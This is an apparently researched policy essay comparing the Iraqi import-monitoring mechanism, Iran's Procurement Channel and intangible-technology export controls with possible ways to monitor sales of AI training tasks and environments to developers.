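After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council wanted to be able to lift sanctions on Iraq someday and still track its imports. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995), numbered S/1995/1017, sets out the plan. Resolution 1051, *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996), made it binding on all states on 27 March 1996. The plan was meant to get information to inspectors before the goods arrived, and its drafters insisted that it was not a licensing system.

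If an Iraqi pharmaceutical factory wanted to buy a foreign fermenter, which can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, Iraq would send a notice to the inspectors' centre in Baghdad. The centre would forward it to a joint unit at UN headquarters in New York. The IAEA ran the unit with the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile work. The unit would give the transaction a number, which Iraq would pass to the supplier, and the supplier's government would then file its own notice. Both notices had to arrive before shipment and state the supplier, the item, the end user or consignee, and the expected shipping date.

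The number let staff match notices without guessing, since a buyer and a seller often describe the same machine differently. Because one office served all governments, staff could also add up purchases from different countries. If Iraq imported more of a dual-use material than its civilian industry and exports could account for, or a better grade than they needed, the unit would first tell Iraq to stop arranging purchases. It would then recommend that all states make no new commitments to supply the item.

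If inspectors found an item that Iraq should have declared but had not, there was a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought it for a forbidden purpose, and they could have it destroyed or removed. Iraq could not avoid this by claiming a civilian use, as Matrix Churchill's customers had done. Inspectors could tag declared equipment, visit the site where it was supposed to be, and search elsewhere without notice. Iraq also had to keep contracts, letters of credit and shipping documents on file, and send copies with each item to its destination.

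The drafters also tried to cover middlemen by defining a supplier as any party to the transaction that became aware the goods were going to Iraq, so a broker could count. A transit country had to report goods if it learned, after they left their country of origin, that they were bound for Iraq. According to the *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*, the definitions covered "technology" as well as hardware, including manuals, designs, computer models, training and consulting. But governments had to scrutinise such assistance only as far as their own laws allowed, and the plan's main safeguards (tags, border checks and inspections) did not suit services such as training.

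Inspectors had already seen how useful a second account could be. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, describes how inspectors identified a supplier of bacterial growth medium from packaging found in Iraq. The company told them what types and quantities it had sold, and they used the figures to press Iraq, which disclosed parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995. Iraq knew that inspectors had been talking to its suppliers but not exactly what they had learned, so in many cases it named companies the inspectors had never heard of. The shared number reduced this advantage, because Iraq and its supplier had to be in touch before filing and could agree on a story.

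### How the notices fared

The system was fully running by October 1996. UNSCOM (1997) reported that Iraq and supplier governments were sending notices, and that the trial had been valuable. In the same six months, however, inspectors visited sites with several hundred pieces of undeclared dual-use equipment. Factories had often given accurate information to the Iraqi office responsible for declarations, and the office had altered it before passing it on. The inspectors discovered this because they could visit the factories, and the office's forms alone would have given them a false account.

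A year later UNSCOM (1998) counted about 50 transactions in its latest reporting period, about six months. It lacked the staff and money to carry out its procedures fully even at that volume, while sanctions were still preventing most trade. Supplier governments were generally cooperative but often unsure which goods they had to report. For comparison, if each of the 35 young environment companies that Kourabi and Patel counted had two customers and signed a new contract with each every quarter, they would make about 140 sales in six months. Software could match most of the notices, but people would still have to investigate the discrepancies.

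UNMOVIC later found no evidence that Iraq tried to use its declared imports for forbidden weapons between 1996 and 1998. But inspectors did find dual-use goods that Iraqi facilities had acquired without notice. Iraq said they came from private traders on the "local market". The goods were foreign, so by Iraq's account they had passed through a local seller between the importer and the factory.

After the inspectors left in December 1998, supplier governments kept sending notices. Iraq continued to write its own but did not hand them over until inspections were about to resume in November 2002. Meanwhile, it rebuilt its buying network. A state trading company used one Iraqi and one foreign trader to import at least 380 engines from SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles for the organisation that built Iraq's missiles. Iraq used some of its imports in the Al Samoud-2, a missile that UNMOVIC ruled forbidden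 in February 2003.

UNMOVIC still considered the mechanism an example of efficient trade regulation, though less effective without inspectors. That seems a little generous, because the system kept running for four years while Iraq imported hundreds of missile engines, and the notices from foreign governments gave no assurance about goods that nobody had announced. The system also never handled the trade it was designed for, because the Council kept the sanctions in place until 2003.

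### An approved channel for Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. The deal let Iran buy nuclear and dual-use goods legally, but only through a new Procurement Channel. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, which they updated the following year, describe how a sale went through:

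1. A company asked its own government for permission to sell an item, with an end-use document from Iran's atomic energy organisation or its industry ministry.
2. The government sent a proposal to the Security Council.
3. UN officials forwarded it to the Procurement Working Group, in which the six powers and Iran had one vote each.
4. The group had 20 days, extendable to 30, to reject the proposal. If it did not, the sale could go ahead.
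5. After delivery, the exporting country could send people to Iran to check how the buyer was using the goods.

Four governments submitted only 16 proposals between the start of the deal in January 2016 and the middle of June 2017, with about two-thirds coming from Germany. The goods included machine tools, frequency changers, capacitors and carbon fibre. Six proposals named the car industry as the end user and two named oil and gas. Other end users included makers of cans, cement and medicines. Albright and Stricker point out that Iran and other states had used the car, oil and dental industries as cover for weapons purchases, although car factories also have legitimate reasons to buy machine tools.

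Albright and Stricker severely criticize the channel, mainly over the time allowed for review. Officials told them that each agency reviewing a proposal usually had one to five days, which is very little time to find out whether an Iranian company has links to the military. If an agency failed to object in time, that counted as approval. Albright and Stricker wanted the United States to start from a presumption of refusal.

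By mid-2017, no country was known to have visited a buyer after delivery to check how it was using dual-use goods, and only the supplying country had the right to do so. Russia and China obtained exemptions for their work at two Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow and Arak, so the group received notice of those transfers but could not block them. Russia opposed compulsory electronic forms, which meant officials had to retype emailed documents. It also proposed deleting the record of past refusals to Iranian buyers, which reviewers most need when they have only a few days to decide.

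Iran did not have to tell the group what it was asking foreign companies for. Albright and Stricker describe two cases in which its atomic energy organisation sought sensitive goods beyond what they thought it needed. A government noticed and intended to refuse both. Iran could have asked suppliers elsewhere, and it would have broken the deal only if it received the goods. German intelligence also found that Iran kept seeking equipment for ballistic missiles throughout 2016, mostly outside the channel. The group could therefore learn a lot from the proposals about buyers who were willing to apply, but much less about those who were not.

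The United States left the deal in May 2018, but the other members kept the channel open. By May 2025 the working group had met 99 times, but it had reviewed no proposals in the latest six months, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). UN sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered a clause in the resolution that had put the deal into effect. China, Iran and Russia dispute this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). They argue that the three governments had stopped meeting their own commitments and had no right to use the clause, and that the resolution expired on 18 October. The Procurement Channel is closed on either view, but governments that disagree about which rules apply will also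 disagree about what to report.

### Krawec's ratings of the IAEA's tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She considered how hard a tool would be to build, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discussed three in detail.

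She rates an open-source database highly feasible. The IAEA's version searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and collects new articles, papers and announcements twice a day. The software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI from company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, without permission from any government or developer.

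Krawec does not list sales of training data among the database's contents, but they would fit. Environment companies announce their funding, advertise for staff and sometimes boast about their customers, as Halluminate's chief executive did. A database would give a monitor the current list of vendors it needs before it can ask anyone for reports, though it would not expose a buyer who insisted on secrecy.

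Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests, and Krawec suggests adding incident reports, outside audits and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. She thinks companies might agree to this to avoid stricter laws. But developers in her scheme would report on themselves, whereas the IAEA's trade outreach is valuable because sellers report on buyers. A developer hiding a forbidden agent would be unlikely to report it.

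Nuclear facilities give the IAEA an itemised inventory of their nuclear material. Krawec's AI equivalent is a confidential list of the chips, servers and other hardware in a data centre, but she rates it low because no international body has the power to demand one. No international body has the power to require notices of data sales either, but a single country could require them from vendors and developers within its own territory. A US law would reach the four largest vendors.

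### One contract declared twice

Suppose a country with a tools-only rule required both parties to declare every environment contract worth more than $100,000. A developer that says it is building a tool for tax accountants buys a copy of an accounting program and a set of tasks. The fields in this hypothetical declaration follow the Iraqi notices, with a few added for files.

| Field | Buyer's notice | Vendor's notice |
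| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract number | 0417 | 0417 |
| Contents | Accounting program, 120 tasks | Accounting program, 300 tasks |
| Median time for a skilled person | 4 hours | 11 hours |
| Purpose | Training a tax tool | Training; product unknown |
| Price | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Delivery | 1 March | 1 March, then monthly until August |
| Recipient of the files | The buyer | The buyer and a sister company |
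| File fingerprints | One | Six |

A file fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, so if both parties report the same code, they almost certainly have the same file.

The mismatch in the number of tasks may have an innocent explanation. If the first delivery contained 120 tasks and the next five contained 36 each, the total would be 300, and the buyer may have forgotten to update its notice. The Iraqi rules required both sides to report such changes. The price supports the vendor's figure of 300. At $600,000, 300 tasks come to $2,000 each, which is at the top of the usual range that Barber and Denain reported, while 120 tasks would come to $5,000 each, well above it.

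The completion times matter more, because the trial list entry set its threshold at eight hours. The later tasks may be longer, or the two companies may have timed different people. The monitor could ask the vendor for its timesheets and give a sample of the tasks to accountants. The monitor should also ask whether the sister company has an accounting product. If not, the buyer's stated purpose does not explain why the sister company needs the files.

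A missing notice would be a stronger lead than any of these differences. If only the vendor files, the buyer may be hiding the purchase, and a law modelled on the Iraqi rules would presume so. If only the buyer files, the vendor may be abroad or may not know the rule, as some supplier governments didn't in 1998. The buyer may also have invented the sale to account for tasks it stole. If neither files, the monitor has nothing to compare. A vendor with only one customer would have a strong motive to join that customer in not filing. In the Iraqi system, the second notice came from the supplier's government, which usually had less to gain from the sale than the supplier did.

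The monitor could also use the register to measure the breadth of a developer's purchases, which the trial list entry missed. If the tax-tool developer also bought tasks in chip design and hospital administration from two other vendors, the three purchases together would be a reason for suspicion, even if each pair of notices matched perfectly.

The office would lack a record made by somebody outside the deal. Ardhammar can compare a government's declaration with customs data that traders and customs offices produced for other reasons. A set of training tasks has no customs code of its own, and no border officer records its weight, value or destination when the buyer downloads it. Payment records could fill part of this gap by confirming the $600,000, but they would not confirm the number of tasks, their length or who received them.

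Even complete notices would not show where a task set is or how it is being used. Inspectors in Iraq could find a declared fermenter, read its tag and see what it was growing, and the fermenter could be in only one factory at a time. A developer can copy a task set to any number of machines in a few minutes and reuse it to train other models. The check for excess imports in Iraq compared quantities with civilian need. A similar check on task sets could miss a change in use, because the same 300 accounting tasks could train a permitted tool this year and a forbidden agent next year without a new order.

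The presumption against undeclared items would also be harder to apply. An inspector with access to the developer's servers could compute fingerprints of the task sets there and check them against the register. But engineers routinely correct faulty tasks, and each correction would make a declared file look undeclared. Developers also write their own tasks, which a law about sales would not require them to report. An inspector who found a set with no matching notice would have to work out whether the developer had bought it secretly, edited a declared set, or made it in-house.

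## Monitoring services that leave no shipment

Governments have tried to control know-how for almost as long as they have controlled machines. In the 1970s, the Western states that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc agreed to control technical data and assistance as well as goods, but only "insofar as national legislation allowed". *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that this qualification reflected how hard such controls were to apply. Officials call a transfer intangible when technology passes by email, download, conversation, training or service, with no physical shipment. Nearly all sales of AI training tasks would fit this definition.

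### What counts as an export

The groups of supplier states that coordinate export controls define software and technology in almost the same way. Software is a collection of programs. Technology is the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, in the form of technical data or technical assistance. Technical data can be written down, as in blueprints, formulae, models and manuals. Technical assistance means instruction, training, skills and consulting, which depend mostly on knowledge people carry in their heads. The law treats a manual sent by email much like the same manual on paper.

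Technology controls usually depend on a listed item and cover only the information needed to give that item its controlled performance. Officials can find it hard to say which information that includes. British officials had this problem over joint nuclear research projects with India, some of which used Indian experiments to check British computer models of reactors. In *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers*, published by King's College London, Scott, Peel and colleagues (2020) ask whether an engineer needs a validated model to build a reactor component. The officials decided that none of the projects needed a licence.

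Two exemptions matter for AI. One covers information in the public domain, meaning that anybody may pass it on without restriction. The other covers basic scientific research, which people do mainly to learn fundamental principles and not for a specific practical purpose. (Software that is generally available to the public is also exempt.)

Courts can read these exemptions more narrowly than researchers do. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier was preparing a paper on a bird flu strain that his team had modified so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him to get an export licence before publishing. He got one under protest, and his medical centre went to court, arguing that the work was basic research and that the information was already public. A district court sided with the government in 2013. Two years later an appeal court ruled that the centre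 had no standing because it had received its licence.

Export rules also depend on borders, and it is hard to say when a file crosses one. The European Union's 2009 regulation, which it replaced in 2021, counted sending a file out of the EU or making it available to someone outside as an export. It covered speech only over the telephone. Teaching the same material to a foreign student in a European lecture hall did not require a licence under the regulation, though some member states had their own rules. The United States treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as a "deemed export".

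Governments also disagree about when storing data in the cloud counts as an export. In 2018 Germany treated moving controlled data to a server outside the EU as an export, while Britain went by the location of the person opening the data. A developer that rents computers in several countries could therefore need a licence under German rules, but not British ones, to move the same set of tasks.

None of these rules applies when an American vendor sells to an American developer and no foreign national is involved. To enforce a tools-only rule at home, a monitor would need a domestic law, such as one requiring both companies to declare the contract.

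### Three AI purchases under these rules

The first case is a finished environment that the vendor delivers as a file, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. The program is software, and the task instructions and reference answers are technical data. Export rules would normally cover them only if they were specially designed or required for a listed item, and the nuclear and dual-use lists have no entry for an autonomous general agent. A government could list the agent, which would also cover whatever a developer requires to build it. It could also list the environments directly, as the trial entry for training tasks does. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list provides a precedent for this, since it controls the technology for protecting aircraft electronics against electromagnetic pulses without tying it to a listed product.

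The public-domain exemption would remove open collections of coding tasks from control. A vendor that sold the same spreadsheet copy to anyone who paid might also claim the copy was generally available. That argument would be weak for the exclusive contracts Barber and Denain described.

Tasks written to a client's order are technical data when delivered, even though the client bought a service. For example, a hospital-software company might order 100 tasks on scheduling operations from a vendor, which would hire hospital administrators to write them. The basic-research exemption would almost certainly not apply, because a customer commissioned the work for a practical purpose.

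Expert labour sold by the hour comes closest to technical assistance. A doctor who corrects a model's diagnoses is giving instruction, but to a model rather than a person. The definitions list kinds of help without specifying who must receive it, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this counts. Controls on assistance are also the weakest part of the system. The EU rules that Bromley and Maletta describe covered assistance mainly for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. The "support" clause in the American statement of May 2025 is unusually broad by comparison.

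### A fuel test in Norway

The closest parallel to a custom-written set of tasks is a case involving Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which ran a research reactor at Halden and sold tests to foreign clients. In September 2010 the operator of the Brazilian navy's nuclear programme asked for help developing fuel pellets for a nuclear-powered submarine. The two sides signed a contract a year later. IFE made the fuel sample itself, to Brazilian specifications, using 20.2 grams of uranium. It tested the sample in the reactor and reportedly sent the results to Brazil in digital form.

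No nuclear material crossed a border, so customs officers had nothing to inspect, and IFE did not apply for a licence. Newspapers in Brazil and Norway reported on the work in May 2013. IFE then admitted supplying controlled technology without licences to Brazil, Russia, Argentina, France and the United States, and the police opened an investigation. Scott and colleagues found no published outcome.

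IFE had asked its clients for end-user declarations, but its research director, Fridtjov Øwre, admitted to a Norwegian newspaper that the institute did not know "what an organization in another country does with the information". Scott and colleagues think that the results needed a licence and that the basic-research exemption could not apply to a commissioned test. They add that a licence application would have alerted the government in time to block the transfer or set conditions.

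An AI vendor would know about as much as IFE did. It would have the client's specifications, a signed promise about end use and a copy of what it delivered. IFE even knew from the start that the fuel was for a submarine, but nobody at the institute told the licensing office.

### A professor's luggage and an open server

In April 2005 the US Air Force gave a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a $749,751 contract to study plasma actuators, which use electrically charged air to steer drones. The company hired John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee who owned part of it. His subcontract stated that export controls applied, but Roth insisted on using a Chinese doctoral student, Xin Dai. The company gave Xin the basic research and an American student the sensitive work, but the two soon began sharing it.

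University officials warned Roth several times not to take sensitive data to China. When he returned from a lecture tour there in May 2006, customs agents met him at Detroit airport and photocopied the papers in his luggage. They found one of Xin's reports and an agenda showing that Roth had lectured on the project. The FBI then seized his computer and a thumb drive from his home, and found another report and a draft paper that Xin had emailed to him in China through a Chinese professor.

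The university told the government about the violations it learned of. Daniel Sherman, Roth's former student and a co-founder of the company, pleaded guilty and gave prosecutors emails and journal entries. In July 2009 a judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison. He had passed on the technology by teaching in Tennessee, lecturing in China, carrying a laptop and receiving an email. The prosecutors still had plenty of evidence, because the contract spelled out the rule and the people involved kept records of what they did.

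The Georgia Institute of Technology leaked a restricted course by accident. An instructor who was about to retire had recorded his course on infrared technology, which the military uses to aim weapons, so that his successor could learn it. The university's media staff had trouble copying the video to a DVD, so they put the files on a server, forgetting about the restrictions. Anyone on the internet could open the files from 19 November 2009 until 4 December, when the instructor noticed and staff secured them at once.

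The server's logs recorded 676 views from 36 countries. All 16 views of the video came from the United States, but the 660 views of the slides included some from China, Pakistan and Iran. The university traced most of the addresses in the Americas, Western Europe and Australia. It could not trace those in China and Iran, where large blocks of internet addresses tend to be registered to the government rather than to specific users. The university waited almost six months to tell the State Department.

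The access log worked as designed but did not identify the viewers of most concern. A vendor's log would have the same weakness, but a vendor usually gives each customer an account, so the log would at least show whose password opened the file.

A journalist, a customs search and an embarrassed instructor revealed these transfers, not a routine audit of records. The catalogue may exaggerate how often such transfers come to light, since it includes only discovered cases. Its cases also come from universities and research institutes, which may keep looser records than commercial vendors.

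### Records, visits and visas

Bromley and Maletta conclude that enforcement depends heavily on companies and researchers knowing the rules and policing themselves. To comply, they may have to record every email, upload and download that contains controlled technology, and check the nationalities of the audience at a talk. A government can make such records a condition of a licence, but its inspectors may struggle to detect falsified ones. Dutch customs officials told SIPRI that they could demand high security for data in the cloud, but that it was unclear how they would check it or notice that a company was generating false data.

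Records are more useful once somebody is suspicious. Yu Long, an engineer at United Technologies Research Center in Connecticut, took the required export-control training and signed the forms promising to protect sensitive information. In November 2014 a search of his luggage at Newark airport turned up sensitive documents on titanium for military aircraft. A review of his employer's computer records showed that he had printed them while he worked there. The company had this evidence before the search, but apparently nobody had looked for it.

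Regular inspections can make records harder to fake. Britain gives some exporters open licences, which cover many shipments under one authorisation, based partly on their past conduct. Inspectors then visit to check compliance. A monitor of AI vendors could similarly let a vendor sell ordinary tasks without applying each time, provided that the vendor kept copies of what it sold and let inspectors compare them with its invoices.

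Some governments also screen people. In 2018 Britain required postgraduate students from outside most of Europe to obtain a certificate before studying certain sensitive subjects. France required security clearance for work in protected research sectors. But Dutch courts had ruled that screening by nationality was discriminatory unless an international obligation required it.

A case at a UN-backed space-science centre in India shows why screening is needed. A UN panel found that several of the 30 North Koreans who had studied there between 1996 and 2016 had ties to sanctioned weapons programmes. The panel compared the course modules with what a missile designer would need to know.

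Visa checks would do little about AI training, because the experts who write tasks can work from home for a client abroad. In 2018 Bromley and Maletta were unsure whether anyone had ever passed on controlled know-how through internet calls. AI developers now routinely buy remote expert work.

Governments can also review foreign takeovers, because a buyer gets a company's technology and staff without an export. Iraq did this when it bought Matrix Churchill. Environment vendors are small and easily sold, as Deeptune's sale to Mercor showed, so a developer could get a library of tasks by buying the company that wrote it. Foreign-investment rules would not cover a domestic buyer. A tools-only rule would have to require notice whenever a vendor is taken over, including when a defunct startup is bought for its code.

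### When data is not enough

The evidence that Bromley and Maletta reviewed suggests that stolen or purchased data often has limited impact without people who know how to use it, and that even data and know-how together may achieve little without controlled goods. In the best-known example, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb. Soviet scientists needed another four years to explode their own, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project took. They lacked the judgement that the Americans had built up through repeated tests.

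A Chinese aircraft-engine company had a similar experience in the 1970s, when it arranged to assemble the Rolls-Royce Spey engine and hoped to learn how to copy it. Rolls-Royce offered training and help, but the company failed to master the technology, partly because it made so few engines and partly because it was reluctant to tell the British what it was doing.

A lack of know-how usually slows a determined programme without stopping it, and it slows later programmes less than earlier ones. Weapons scientists have written down some of what they once learned only by experience, and computers now do calculations that once required skilled people.

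Training environments can replace more expert help than blueprints can. An engineer still has to build what a blueprint describes, while an environment runs as delivered. Its grader also contains some of an expert's judgement in a form that a computer can apply. If a tax accountant writes a rubric that takes off marks for a missed deduction, the developer can apply it thousands of times without speaking to an accountant. A monitor therefore should not assume that a hidden developer with a complete task set will have to hire experts in each field before using it.

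The finding about goods holds up better. To use the task files, the developer needs a model to train, chips to run the attempts and update the weights, and engineers who can keep the training stable. Hardware monitors already look for large amounts of computing, and a buyer with no visible access to chips is either reselling the tasks or hiding its computers.

The developer needs less computing if it starts from a downloaded open model, because it can skip pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Training such a model on a few hundred office tasks might fit in a data centre too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Training a model to handle long, varied work in many fields would take far more attempts, and probably a site that is harder to hide.

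Secrecy also makes purchased tasks less useful, because a vendor needs the model's scores to set the right difficulty. A developer that withholds its scores is in the same position as the Chinese engine company. It will get tasks that are too easy or too hard, or will need its own staff to adjust them. But refusing to share scores is only weak evidence of a forbidden project, because honest developers also guard them.

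### What a task-writing service leaves behind

A service without a shipment still leaves records in several places. For a developer that ordered tasks from a vendor, the table shows which records a monitor might find, who holds each one, and what power the monitor would need to obtain it.

| Trace | Who holds it | What it could show | How a monitor could see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract and order specification | Vendor and buyer | Fields, length and difficulty of the tasks; any unusual grader | Reporting law, licence condition or court order |
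| Invoices and bank transfers | Both companies, their auditors and banks | Price, dates and who really paid | Court order, or a bank's report of suspicious activity |
| Payments to task writers | Vendor, payment company and tax office | How many people worked on the order, and when | Court order; tax-secrecy laws may block sharing |
| Job postings | Recruitment sites and archives | Which experts the vendor wanted | No special power, since anyone can read them |
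| File-transfer and access logs | Vendor, cloud company and buyer | Which account downloaded the files, and when | Court order, or a foreign government's help if the server is abroad |
| Workers' knowledge | The people who wrote and checked the tasks | What the tasks asked a model to do | Voluntary interview, summons or a protected tip-off |

The order specification is probably the most valuable of these. It records what the buyer asked for before anyone had a reason to disguise it, including requests that the vendor turned down.

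Job postings are the only trace that an outsider can collect without anyone's help. A vendor that suddenly advertises for hospital administrators, chip designers and tax lawyers is probably filling a broad order, or several narrow ones. The postings would rarely name the client, but an independent group could report anything odd to a government that could ask for the contract.

The workers are the trace a secretive buyer would find hardest to control. If writing and checking one of the accounting tasks takes 20 hours, a set of 300 would take 6,000 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for 30 people. They might not know who the client was, but they would understand what they were making, unlike the workers at SCOPE, the Malaysian centrifuge workshop. Vendors commonly ask task writers to sign confidentiality agreements, so the law would have to say that these agreements cannot stop workers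 from talking to the monitor.

Companies may delete access logs after a few months, and recruitment sites take down old advertisements. US export rules require exporters to keep their records for five years. A rule for task vendors would need to set a similar period and cover copies of the tasks as well as the paperwork.

If a developer hires the experts as its own employees, most of the traces stay in its payroll files and on its internal servers, and the monitor loses the vendor as a source of information.

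### The objection that AI has no uranium

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that non-proliferation is the wrong starting point. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. AI has no such material. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, competitors can learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can also copy it again.

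They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance. This makes monitoring harder, because monitors can estimate how many centrifuges it takes to enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a year but have no equivalent figure for training tasks.

Klyman and Piliero (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) write that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are "relatively easy to notice" when they cross borders, whereas almost nobody can stop an openly released model from spreading. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states built the nuclear system because they agreed that the danger was real and knew what it was. There is no comparable agreement on how AI would cause a catastrophe,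 and he expects little collective action without one.

The cartel argument seems right to me, and it applies even more to training tasks than to chips, because developers can make their own tasks. If every vendor refused to sell to a developer, the developer would lose time and money but could probably carry on.

But monitoring purchases is different from withholding a material. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Hatz accepts that many nuclear institutions would not work if copied directly, but finds the comparison useful for other purposes, including learning what will fail. Several proposals in the review combine functions from multiple bodies, such as the IAEA and the civil aviation organisation, without adopting any of them whole. That gives some support to judging nuclear tools one at a time,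 as Krawec did when she rated the IAEA's tools for use on AI.

The nuclear record supports it more directly. Much of the evidence about hidden programmes came from goods that were not scarce. Iraq built its calutrons from uncontrolled goods, and SCOPE worked with uncontrolled aluminium. Investigators learned about Iraq's capacitors and bacterial growth medium from sellers, who did not need a monopoly to have useful information.

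Centrifuges were also harder to notice than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since Khan's network shipped whole machines to Iran years before governments broke it up.

This reply answers the argument about scarcity better than it answers Stewart's point. A government that sees no danger in autonomous agents has no reason to collect vendors' records or share them. That matters less while four American companies hold most of the market and one government could require their records. It would matter a great deal if developers could buy tasks of the same quality from a country that didn't require such records.

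## Judging what a purchase record proves

A monitor with a record of a suspicious purchase still has to work out what the buyer wanted the goods for. Analysts faced this problem with Iran's purchases in the early 1990s and an Iraqi order for aluminium tubes in 2001. Both countries bought through intermediaries, told suppliers the goods had a harmless purpose, and asked for goods suited to a centrifuge plant. Analysts inferred a secret nuclear programme in both cases. They were broadly right about Iran but wrong about Iraq, and the US government used the mistaken inference to help argue for the war it began in March 2003.

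### Telexes from a university

Iran's Physics Research Centre opened in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran. According to the IAEA (2011), Iran said the centre's job was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the defence ministry. The centre's buyers wrote to foreign suppliers by telex, a system for sending typed messages between numbered machines. Western intelligence agencies intercepted some of the messages, and the Institute for Science and International Security later obtained about 1,600. Albright and Brannan's *The Physics Research Center Telexes* describes efforts to buy goods for centrifuges, heavy-water production and uranium conversion (the chemistry that prepares uranium for enrichment), as well as computer codes useful to a weapons programme.

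Many orders went out in the name of Sharif University of Technology. In 1991 its head, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed a letter assuring a European supplier that its goods were for teaching and student research. When a payment problem arose, the Frankfurt branch of an Iranian bank sent its questions to the centre's telex number, not the university's. Albright and Brannan conclude that the centre was probably the real buyer. The same supplier refused to quote for other items because the university's request indicated they were for uranium enrichment. Albright and Brannan write in *Telexes* that the buyers apparently ordered ceramic balls in the name of Kala Naft, an oil-industry purchasing company, without involving it.

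The IAEA began investigating these purchases in 2004, eight years before the institute published its main studies of them. *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (Porter, 2014) argues that the investigation cleared Iran. In 2007 and 2008 Iran produced manuals, funding requests, invoices and shipping papers to show that university staff had asked the head of the centre, who was also a professor at the university, to help them buy equipment. The physicists wanted vacuum equipment for experiments with thin coatings, and ring magnets for demonstrations of electromagnetism. The mechanical engineers wanted a balancing machine, which can also balance centrifuge rotors, and inspectors found it in their department. In February 2008 the IAEA declared the matter "no longer outstanding at this stage".

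Porter is probably right about some of these goods. The balancing machine is good evidence for Iran's account, although at least 13 years had passed since the order and somebody could have moved it. But the IAEA left more questions open than he implies. Its 2011 report shows that it still wanted Iran to explain possibly nuclear-related purchases by military-related institutes and companies.

Other kinds of evidence then supported the suspicion about the centre itself. By 2011 more than ten governments had given the IAEA information, including procurement, travel and financial records, and the agency had interviewed people involved in the work. Governments told it that Iran had managed an undeclared nuclear programme through the centre. Iran said the largest set of documents was forged but confirmed some of the people, places and organisations named in it. The IAEA judged in its *Final Assessment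 on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's director general told its board that the work did not go beyond studies and acquiring certain skills.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian and two other sites had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear program" until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). One of the sites was a small uranium conversion plant at Varamin. The IAEA assessed that Iran had set it up under the Physics Research Centre in 1997, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Iran still denies having had a weapons programme. The Permanent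 Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* cites the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes.

### Sixty thousand tubes

In late 2000 or early 2001, a Jordanian trading company ordered 60,000 aluminium tubes on behalf of Iraq's military-industry commission. According to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003), they were made of 7075-T6 alloy, and each was 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick and an anodised coating to resist corrosion. The tubes cost about $15 each, or $900,000 in all. The alloy is strong enough that the dual-use list covers the tubes, and UN resolutions also barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose without going through the UN.

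The order passed from a Baghdad trader to the Jordanian company, then to an Australian dealer and a Chinese factory. When the dealer asked about the end use, the Jordanian company replied that a Canadian firm would machine the tubes into flanges and pulleys for cars. A letter from the Canadian firm, signed "Bob Abraham", said the same. Albright called Abraham in 2003 and found that he was Bashir Ibrahim, who owned the Jordanian company. The first 2,000 or so tubes left Hong Kong in May 2001, and Jordan seized them.

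A CIA analyst known in the press as Joe, who had worked on the US centrifuge programme, concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. They resembled a 1950s design named after the engineer Gernot Zippe, and the size of the order suggested a large plant. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2001) conceded that Iraq might want them for rocket casings but stressed their "extremely high" tolerances, meaning that the factory had to match the specified dimensions very closely. The US intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 estimated that Iraq would need 25,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for two weapons a year.

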